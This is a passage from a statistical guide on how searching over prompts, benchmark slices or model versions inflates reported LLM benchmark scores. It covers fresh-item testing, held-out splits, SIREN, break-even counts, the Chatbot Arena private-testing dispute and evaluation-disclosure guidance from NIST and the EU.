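A developer who kept no record of the search can still publish a valid score by testing the chosen prompt or slice on fresh items, whose results played no part in the choice. The ordinary 95% interval is correct on those items, so the developer doesn't need a list of candidates or a larger multiplier.

### Why the search stops mattering

Suppose a search of any kind ended with candidate J, and let Y(J) be its score on the fresh items. Nothing about those items affected the choice, so whichever candidate j won, they are an ordinary random draw. For every j,

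P(θ(j) ∈ Y(j) ± 1.96 × se(j) | J = j) ≈ 95%

Coverage is therefore about 95% for each possible winner, while a universal interval guarantees it only on average over winners. The argument doesn't involve the losing candidates, so it holds no matter how many there were or whether an engineer read the failed answers between rounds. Kuchibhotla and colleagues make the same point about regression, citing work by Rinaldo and colleagues. If an analyst chooses a model on one part of the data and computes the interval on an independent part, the interval is valid however the model was chosen, formally or informally.

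In the running example, the best slice scored 71% on its original 100 items. On 500 new questions about the same subject, the model would score about 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 56–64%. The margin of error for 500 items is at most 4.4 points, which is 1.96 × √(0.25/500) at 50% accuracy. By comparison, the correction for a 20-token prompt that someone wrote after seeing results was about 18 points, even with 1,000 items.

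Reanalyzing the old scores can't fully replace the new run. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, prove this for systems that generate several answers, have a judge score each one several times, and return the answer with the highest average. No formula that uses only those scores gives an unbiased estimate of how good the returned answers are for every possible pattern of judge noise. A single new score of the returned answer removes the bias, but the estimate is very noisy. Their theorem concerns judge scores rather than benchmark items, but the bias has the same cause.

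### Running the test

1. Freeze the candidate. For a prompt, this means the full text, the model version, the settings, the software and the grader. For a slice, it means the rule that decides which items belong.
2. Draw new items or unlock a reserved set, after fixing their number and committing to publish the result.
3. Run the candidate on them once.
4. Report the new score with its ordinary interval, and give the old score separately as the result of the search.

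Adding the old items to the new ones would bring back part of the bias. If a model got 71 of the first 100 items in the best slice right and 300 of 500 new ones, the combined score would be 61.8%, almost two points higher than the 60% on the new items alone.

To claim an improvement, the developer should run the original prompt on the same fresh items and compute the interval for the difference between the two prompts' scores. Comparing the original prompt's scores on the old and fresh items also helps show whether the fresh items are harder. If the original prompt's score drops by 4 points and the chosen prompt's by 11, difficulty probably explains about 4 points of the chosen prompt's drop.

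If a slice is defined only by a list of old item numbers, evaluators can rerun those items but can't test the slice on fresh ones, because they can't tell which new items would belong to it. They can write a rule that fits the list, but the fresh test then estimates the score on the slice defined by the rule, which may differ from the original slice.

### How much prompt search exaggerates

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection inflated prompt scores by testing the chosen prompts on 600 held-out items. In their main experiments, small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions over 20 rounds. Each round produced four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of selection items. The final score on the selection items was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy when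 the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256.

They also tested GEPA, a prompt optimizer that rewrites instructions based on observed failures, using a newer model and a starting instruction that already worked well. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC) and bank customers' questions (Banking77), and solving school math problems (GSM8K).

| Search | Selection items | Gain on selection items | Gain on held-out items |
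|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Rewriting a good instruction, TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Rewriting a good instruction, TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Rewriting a good instruction, Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Rewriting a good instruction, Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

These are averages over four or five runs, so the small held-out gains are uncertain. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so these averages don't cast doubt on them.

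Hu and Tang give a formula for the average exaggeration in a single round on fresh selection items:

κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here s is the spread of the candidates' true gains, e is the noise in each candidate's score that the others don't share, and κ is the expected largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, where K is the number of candidates. For four candidates, κ is 1.03. Suppose their true gains have a spread of 3 points and the noise is 8 points with 16 items. The top-scoring candidate's measured gain is then about 7.7 points too high on average. With 256 items, the noise falls to 2 points and the exaggeration to 1.1.

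Reusing the same selection items made the exaggeration worse. With 16 items, changes accepted in the first round overstated the gain by 9.1 points on average, and after 11 to 20 rounds the current instruction's score was inflated by 13.6 points. With 64 items, the corresponding figures were 3.2 and 7.2 points. The bias grew more slowly than if every round had added as much as the first. One likely reason is that a version with a lucky score is hard to beat, so the program accepts fewer later changes, but the experiment didn't isolate this effect.

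Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the search used with 16 items. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many real gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points takes a few hundred items.

Splitting the selection items during the search was less useful. One version of the program chose a rewrite on half of the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Its final held-out accuracy was on average 1.6 points lower than the simple rule's, a difference that could be due to chance.

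*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a search for better prompts for a model that checks AI-written clinical notes. The search found gains of five to seven points on 20 consultations, but these disappeared on 47 held-out ones, so the researchers kept the original prompts. They had measured those prompts on the held-out set before their last search began, then used the set once at the end. With only 47 consultations, they couldn't rule out a small improvement, but they had no good evidence for one.

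### How many items to hold back

Holding items back makes the search less accurate and the final interval wider than if the developer could use every item for both. If the developer reserves a share f of the items, the margin on those items is 1.96/√f times the standard error for the full set. A universal interval on the full set has a margin of K standard errors, so splitting gives the narrower interval when f is greater than (1.96/K)².

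| Candidates on the list | K | Share to reserve for a narrower interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.80 | more than 49% |
| 50 | 3.28 | more than 36% |
| 1,000 | 4.05 | more than 23% |

Splitting gains little when the list is short. In the running example, reserving half of each 100-item slice gives a margin of 13.6 points at a score of 60%, compared with 16.1 for the universal interval, but it also makes the search more likely to pick the wrong slice. In the earlier example with one slice at 70% and 49 at 60%, halving the items lowers the chance of choosing the better slice from a little over four in ten to about two in ten, and the average true score of the chosen slice from about 64% to 62%.

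Reserving items is also wasteful when choosing a slice. The developer has to reserve 2,500 of the 5,000 items, because any slice might win, and then uses only the 50 that belong to the winner. Collecting new questions on the winning subject after the choice is better. Prompts don't have this problem, because the chosen prompt can run on every reserved item.

Questions that share a passage must stay in the same part of the split, and so must translations of the same question. Otherwise, a prompt that happens to suit one passage scores higher because of it in both the search and the final test.

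### SIREN

SIREN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, spreads the choice over many splits instead of relying on one:

1. A tuning program searches for prompts on development items. The developer then freezes a shortlist of the candidates it kept.
2. The developer runs every shortlisted prompt on a separate pool of items that the tuning program never used.
3. SIREN divides this pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
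4. It turns the scores s(k) from the scoring half into weights, w(k) = exp(s(k)/τ) / Σ exp(s(l)/τ). A prompt with a higher score gets a larger weight, and a lower "temperature" τ puts more of the weight on the best prompt.
5. It averages the prompts' scores on the held-out half, using these weights.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 for ten random splits and averages the results.
7. A multiplier bootstrap gives the interval. Each item gets one random weight across all the splits, and its contribution includes both its effect on the held-out scores and its effect on the prompt weights.

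The result estimates the average score of a system that picks a shortlisted prompt at random with these weights. Zhang and colleagues use gradual weights because always taking the top prompt makes the bootstrap unreliable when two prompts have similar scores. In their simulations of two prompts, the 95% interval's coverage fell to 89.8% when they always took the top prompt, but stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with gradual weights.

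The guarantee applies only after the developer has frozen the shortlist. It covers a new draw of evaluation items but not a new search, which might produce a different shortlist. A company that tunes a new prompt for every client therefore has to repeat both the search and the draw of items.

In one check of this kind, Zhang and colleagues reran the tuning program ten times, on five development samples. The weighted mixture from the original run scored 0.47 points below the average score of the prompts the reruns returned. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.98 to 1.89 points, which is too wide to show that one score can be used in place of the other.

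### Testing the reported advantage

The main experiments used 11 open-weight models on the Math and Law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Two tuning methods, random search and the prompt-optimization software DSPy, searched for prompts using 100 items at four budgets, giving 44 comparisons for each subject and method. The evaluation pools had 1,251 Math and 1,101 Law items, and the shortlists had ten prompts for random search and six for DSPy.

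Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of reporting the result. The naive method reports the highest score on the whole pool. Repeated holdout picks the best prompt on half of the pool, scores it on the other half, and averages the scores over ten splits. The table gives each method's average difference from a common reference score and how often the method agreed with that reference on whether tuning beat the default prompt.

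| Experiment | Naive | Repeated holdout | SIREN | Correct direction: naive | Correct direction: SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 points | +2.25 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

Much of what the naive column shows comes from the choice of reference rather than the winner's curse. The reference is the score of SIREN's own weighted mixture at a temperature of 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the weights at that temperature are almost equal. Suppose ten prompts have true scores spread evenly from 20% to 30%. The best gets a weight of 10.5% and the worst 9.5%, so the mixture scores 25.1%. A developer who correctly reported 30% for the best prompt would appear to exaggerate by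 almost five points. The mixture would score 26.0% at a temperature of 0.1 and 29.5% at 0.01.

The effect can be large. With random search at the lowest budget, Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.4% on Math with the best prompt and 32.5% with the default prompt, while the reference was 21.3%. Choosing the best of ten prompts on 1,251 items should exaggerate the score by about two points at most, so nearly all of the 11-point gap must come from poor prompts in the shortlist, which nobody would deploy.

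The repeated-holdout column makes it possible to separate the two effects. This method never scores a prompt on the items that selected it, so the winner's curse can't explain the gap between its estimate and the reference. On Math with random search, the estimate was still 2.25 points above the reference, about three-quarters of the naive gap. The naive gap exceeds the repeated-holdout gap by 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four experiments. That difference is a reasonable rough ceiling for the average winner's curse here, because it also includes the loss in prompt quality from choosing on half of the items.

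The counts of correct directions have the same problem. On Math with random search, the mixture was usually worse than the default prompt, and SIREN reported this correctly. A developer who plans to deploy the best prompt needs a different comparison.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference in targets, and in an appendix they measure each method against its own target. SIREN's advantage then disappears. The average error is 0.22 points for the naive method and 0.24 for SIREN, and both get the direction right in 165 of 176 comparisons. However, this analysis treats the observed table of scores as the whole population. Luck on those questions therefore counts as ability, and the 0.22 doesn't measure how much the naive score exaggerates performance on new questions.

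Simulations with known true scores are better evidence on that point. With 50 equally good candidates and 500 items, the naive score was 4.29 points too high on average, and its 95% interval contained the true score only 49.3% of the time, compared with 94.4% for SIREN's interval. In another simulation, two systems were equally good, but one had 50 candidates and the other had three. The naive method ranked the system with more candidates first in 94% of trials.

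SIREN therefore corrects a real bias, but few developers need what it estimates at a temperature of 1. A developer with 1,101 unused items can instead use them to test the single prompt the tuning program returned. At 33% accuracy, the ordinary margin is 2.8 points, and the score is for the prompt customers will get. If the developer also wants to use those items to choose among ten shortlisted prompts, the universal interval has a margin of about 4 points.

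### When the split becomes another choice

Kuchibhotla and colleagues object that splitting gives the analyst one more thing to select, the split itself. A different random split might have produced a different result, and they think it unrealistic to expect analysts to try only one. They add that using a single split could even seem irresponsible, since several would show whether the choice is stable. But if an analyst looks at several splits and reports one, the interval doesn't account for that selection.

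Reporting the highest holdout score from repeated random splits can considerably overstate a prompt's true score. Suppose a prompt has a true score of 60% and the developer randomly splits 1,000 items in half 20 times. If that prompt is chosen every time, the highest of its 20 holdout scores is about 2.9 points too high on average, and the usual interval around it contains the true score only about 79% of the time.

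One safeguard is for the developer to publish the random seed, the number that determines the split, before any scores exist. Otherwise, someone who already has the scores could try 20 seeds and announce the best one. Taking the seed from a public lottery draw held after the developer has frozen the item file would serve the same purpose.

Averaging over many splits, as SIREN does, leaves much less room to choose among splits and makes the estimate more precise. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, going from one split to five narrowed the interval by 22%, and going to ten narrowed it by another 4%. However, different prompts may score best on different splits, in which case the average doesn't describe a single prompt.

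Outsiders will find a score most convincing when a third party holds the items, accepts one frozen prompt and publishes the result. Nobody can then choose the split, but readers have to trust the third party to keep the items secret and disclose every submission. The objection about choosing the split is also weaker for benchmarks than for the regressions Kuchibhotla and colleagues had in mind, because a developer can often write new questions after freezing the prompt. No split is then needed, although someone could still collect several new sets and publish only the best result.

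### Leaked and worn-out items

If a benchmark has been public for years, the model may have seen the reserved half in training, even though the search for the best prompt or slice never used it. The interval then describes performance on questions that may have leaked, and reserving more of them doesn't solve the problem. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, advise keeping the final test set out of prompt examples, fine-tuning and training data. For a commercial model whose training data are secret, the safest choice is to use questions written after its training ended.

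A gain on new questions about the same subjects is weak evidence of a gain on other subjects. The test tasks in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* covered 254 topics that the prompt search had not used, so the gain on them is evidence that the optimized prompt helps on unfamiliar topics as well as on new tasks.

A reserved set is no longer fresh once its results influence the choice of prompt, as happens when a developer revises a disappointing prompt and tests again on the same items. A developer who plans to test several prompts can correct for this with a wider margin. Allowing two prompts, both frozen before the test, raises the multiplier to 2.24 and the margin on 500 items from 4.4 to 5.0 points. Allowing ten raises the margin to 6.3 points. For prompts written in response to earlier results, the correction depends on how much the developer learned from each test.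 Fang and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what accuracy would be good enough, which gives the developer a reason to stop testing.

Held-out items stop being fresh fastest when researchers read the failures. *More Debate, Same Evidence* tested its prompts on 120 held-out examples and reports that every prompt, including the original, failed on the same 49. In 40 of those, the system rejected a claim that the evidence supported. That diagnosis is useful for writing the next prompt, but testing that prompt would require another set of fresh items.

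## Judging a published score when the search is not disclosed

Most readers of a benchmark score can't order a fresh test. They see that a model answered 71% of the chemistry questions correctly, and perhaps that there were 100 questions, but not which other prompts or benchmark slices the developer tried. They can still work out how many the developer would have had to try for luck to explain the score.

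### The break-even count

Suppose the developer claims that the model's true score on chemistry is above 60%, a reference value that the results didn't influence. If the true score were exactly 60%, the probability of at least 71 correct answers out of 100 would be

P = Σ C(100,k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(100−k) = 0.0148

where k runs from 71 to 100. (The bell curve gives 0.012.) A Bonferroni correction multiplies P by the number of candidates. For three candidates the product is 0.044, which is below the usual limit of 0.05, but for four it is 0.059. The break-even count is the largest number of candidates at which the claim is still significant:

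break-even count = 0.05 / P, rounded down

For 71 correct answers out of 100, it is 3. The developer in the running example had 50 slices, and the best of 50 reaches 71 or more in about half of all evaluations.

| Result, against a reference of 60% | P | Break-even count |
|---|---|---|
| 71 of 100 | 0.0148 | 3 |
| 75 of 100 | 0.0012 | 42 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.000016 | about 3,000 |
| 355 of 500 (71%) | 0.0000002 | about 250,000 |

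The same 71% score is weak evidence if it comes from 100 items but very strong evidence if it comes from 500. A reader who can learn only one more fact about a score should therefore look for the number of items.

The break-even count also depends on how strict the reader is and where the reference comes from. With a limit of 0.025, which matches the lower end of an ordinary 95% interval, the count for 71 of 100 falls to 1. If the 60% is a rival model's score on 100 other questions, it has its own sampling error, which raises P to about 0.05, and the claim fails if there were even two candidates.

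Public documents sometimes give a rough idea of how many candidates a developer chose from. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a developer who advertises its model's best MMLU subject probably had at least 57 candidates. Public documents don't show how many prompts or unreleased model versions the developer tried, and they leave out some benchmarks too. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Strategic Evaluation* that developers often have private benchmarks that outside evaluators never see.

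### Why the count is only a sensitivity check

A break-even count shows how fragile a claim is, but it doesn't give an interval with 95% coverage. For that, the reader would need to know the true number of candidates, and the developer would need to have fixed the full set before seeing any scores. If a reader guesses that the developer tried about 30 prompts and compares that with a break-even count of 42, the conclusion is still a guess.

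Even an honest count of the prompts tried may not be enough to judge the score if the search was adaptive. Twenty rounds of revision, with only "better" or "not better" as feedback, can lead to about a million different prompts. A developer could truthfully report 20 prompts and still have had far more opportunity to get a high score by luck than a break-even count of 42 allows.

The check can also be too strict when the prompts' errors are correlated. A hundred prompts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 need about the same multiplier as 14 independent ones, so a score of 75 out of 100 could survive that search even though its break-even count is only 42. A low break-even count means the published evidence is weak, but the claim may still be true. A high count rules out lucky selection, though leaked questions or a lenient grader could still have inflated the score.

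### A comparison with finance

Investors have a similar problem when a fund manager advertises the best of many trading strategies tested on past prices. They often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above a safe investment divided by the variability of that return. In 2014 David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio, which compares the winner with the best result that worthless strategies would be expected to produce. With N independent trials, that hurdle is above the average by

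s × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

where s is the spread of the trial results, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The method then calculates how likely it is that the winner's true ratio exceeds the hurdle, allowing for the length of the track record and for returns that don't follow a bell curve.

In the running example, N is 50 and s is 4.9 points, so the hurdle is 11.2 points above 60%, or 71.2%. The published 71% doesn't reach it. Even a score of 72 correct answers, which would reach it, would be weak evidence, because the best of 50 equally good slices scores at least that high in about a third of evaluations.

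The formula needs N and s. An analyst with records of all the trials can estimate how many were effectively independent, for example by grouping similar strategies. An outsider has to get both numbers from the manager, and the formula can't account for trials that the manager left out. The break-even count needs less information because it gives how large N would have to be, which doesn't require an estimate of the actual N.

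### What a count or a full table adds

Suppose a developer publishes a best score of 71 out of 100. If the developer also discloses that it tested 50 candidates, all fixed before the test, the reader can compute the exact interval of 54–84% without seeing the losing scores.

A reader who has item-level scores for every candidate can run a bootstrap, which helps most when the candidates are prompts. For the best of 100 prompts with a correlation of 0.8, knowing only the number of prompts gives a margin of about 15.8 points around a score of 71%. The item-level scores reduce that margin to about 13.3 points.

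Dated run logs are the best way to check that the table is complete, because an auditor can compare the number of runs with the number of columns. The logs also show the order of the runs, which helps an auditor judge whether earlier scores influenced later prompts.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders can occasionally count the candidates themselves. Chatbot Arena let developers test several versions of a model at once without having to publish every result. Singh and colleagues counted these private versions by sampling the Arena's contests between anonymous models from January to March 2025. They found 43 from Meta, with 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none.

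The researchers call this an undisclosed policy that favored a few companies. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows. It adds that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so both sides have an interest in the outcome.

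They also disagree about how much a developer gains. Singh and colleagues simulated the search but report the result inconsistently, as about 100 rating points for ten versions in a summary and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. LMArena objects that the simulation draws ratings from bell curves with an arbitrary spread. It estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

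Much of the gap comes from the assumed spread in scores. The top score among 50 equally good versions is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 points. The two identical copies that Singh and colleagues entered had margins of error of about 20 points, which means standard errors of about 10. With standard errors that large, the top score among 27 equally good versions would be about 20 points too high. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions would need a spread of about 27 points, which voting noise alone is unlikely to produce unless each version receives very few votes.

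The rest of such a gain would have to come from real differences between the versions. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, and a better model deserves a higher rating. But a rival that enters only one version is still at a disadvantage, because it has had no chance to learn which of its own versions voters prefer.

LMArena also says that the bias disappears as new votes come in. This is right, but slow if the rating pools old and new votes. If a model gets 3,000 votes during testing and 2,000 after release, about 60% of the bias remains, or 6.6 of LMArena's 11 points. LMArena planned to label a rating "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. On the same assumptions, a developer who tested exactly ten would gain about 7.5 points and receive no label. A rating based only on votes cast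 after release would avoid this bias.

Singh and colleagues want every submitted result to stay public and each developer to be limited to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena's stated policy is to publish results only for publicly available models, so readers don't see the rating of a version that is never released.

For Meta, the count of 27 allows a rough correction. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.1, so a margin of 20 points becomes about 32. This correction is valid only if the published model was one of the 27 and Meta had fixed all of them before the voting began. If Meta used early votes to build later versions, 27 is too low. A wider margin also doesn't address another problem that Singh and colleagues raise, that there is no guarantee customers can use the same model that appears on the public leaderboard.

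### What current guidance asks evaluators to disclose

Government guidance increasingly asks for the records an auditor would need, though most of it is voluntary. The most specific advice on prompt searches is in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which institutes from nine countries and the European Union issued in July for outside evaluators. It asks them to:

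- document each change to a prompt or setting, the reason for it and its effect on the results;
- record the settings they discarded and why they chose the final ones;
- keep the items for tuning separate from those for the final score;
- report standard errors or intervals;
- keep full logs, and mark each run as debugging, development or final.

The guide calls reusing the tuning items for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but notes that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage. On a 500-item benchmark, 20–30% leaves 100 to 150 items, which gives a margin of error of 8 to 10 points at 50% accuracy. Detecting a 3-point gain requires many more items. The guide doesn't cover tests of AI agents, which many recent headline scores are based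 on.

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a draft with a similar purpose. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary practices for developers, buyers and outside evaluators, and invited comments until March 31. Passages quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) show that the draft tells evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The draft also treats publishing transcripts as an emerging practice and warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the choice of prompt format. This warning matters to auditors because a developer can report a standard error as the guidance advises and still leave out the uncertainty that comes from choosing the prompt.

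A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026), offers templates for public documents about models and datasets. It states that "shall" in these templates creates no legal duty. But a developer who claims to conform must meet the requirements, so an auditor can check the claim. The templates define a model as its architecture and parameters and don't cover complete systems, so a score that depends on special software around the model needs further documentation.

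The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further for developers who sign it, since they can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Reproducibility does little to expose a search, because another laboratory that runs the winning prompt on the same items will get much the same inflated score. An auditor has a better case under internal validity, by arguing that readers can't interpret a best score without knowing which prompts or benchmark slices the developer tried.

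NIST also launched a voluntary program in July 2026 that scores models on data hidden from their developers, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Because developers can't see the data, each score is a fresh-item test.

### Plans made in advance and departures from them

Preregistration means publishing or depositing a dated plan before collecting the data. For a benchmark, the plan would state the target, the prompts and slices, the number of items and which result will be the headline. That result then needs only the ordinary interval.

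Proving that the plan came first is difficult, because a developer can run a public benchmark in private, look at the scores and then register a plan that favors the winner. A preregistered plan is more convincing when an outside evaluator writes it before getting access to the model, which is how the International Network's guide defines preregistration. A plan is also convincing if a developer registers it before anyone has written the test items.

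Economists have long preregistered their experiments. Sarfati and Vilfort (2026), in *“Post” Pre-Analysis Plans*, cite a survey in which 83% of experimental economists accepted departures from a plan if researchers disclosed them. In their main example, researchers studying sleep had planned to measure net savings. Participants unexpectedly withdrew large sums just before the study ended, so the researchers argued that deposits were a better measure.

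Sarfati and Vilfort ask researchers who report an unplanned analysis to state a "deviation set", which is all the results that would have led them to report it. The corrected interval then accounts for readers seeing the analysis only when the data fall in that set. Sarfati and Vilfort recommend publishing the corrected interval beside the usual one.

Suppose a developer's plan names only the suite score, but the developer would add the chemistry score if it were significantly above 60%, which takes at least 69 correct answers on 100 items. A score of 71% is close to this boundary, and the corrected interval is roughly 33–79% instead of 62–80%. A score of 80% is far above it, and the correction only moves the lower end of the interval from 72.2% to 71.7%. If the developer would have reported only the best of 50 slices, the deviation set must also include the condition that chemistry beat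 the other 49.

No correction is needed when the reason for the departure is unrelated to the results. A developer might drop items because a file was corrupted, or add a slice after a pilot test on separate items. OpenAI's omission of 23 SWE-bench tasks is probably such a case.

Developers may not know exactly what they would have done with other results. Sarfati and Vilfort show that the interval remains valid, though less precise, even if the researcher can describe only the part of the deviation set around the actual data. They also suggest that journals could agree on a default assumption, such as that researchers report unplanned findings only when these are significant at the 5% level. A regulator could adopt the same default for benchmark scores. Developers who had a better reason for reporting a slice would then have an incentive to document that reason.

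### A checklist for auditors

| What to request | What the answer permits |
|---|---|
| Number of items and correct answers, and any items that share a passage | The ordinary interval and the break-even count |
| Score on the whole suite | A check on whether the headline slice is typical of the model |
| Number of candidates, including discarded prompts, model versions and graders | A Bonferroni interval, if the developer fixed them all before seeing scores |
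| What the developer saw between rounds of revision | A count of every prompt the search could have reached, if the feedback was brief; otherwise usually no useful interval |
| Item-level scores for every candidate, with dated run logs | A bootstrap interval and a check for missing candidates |
| A plan dated before anyone could run the test | The ordinary interval for the planned result, and a conditional one for a departure whose rule the developer can state |
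| Score of the frozen candidate on fresh items | The ordinary interval, whatever the earlier search looked like |
| No answer | The break-even count, as a sensitivity check only |
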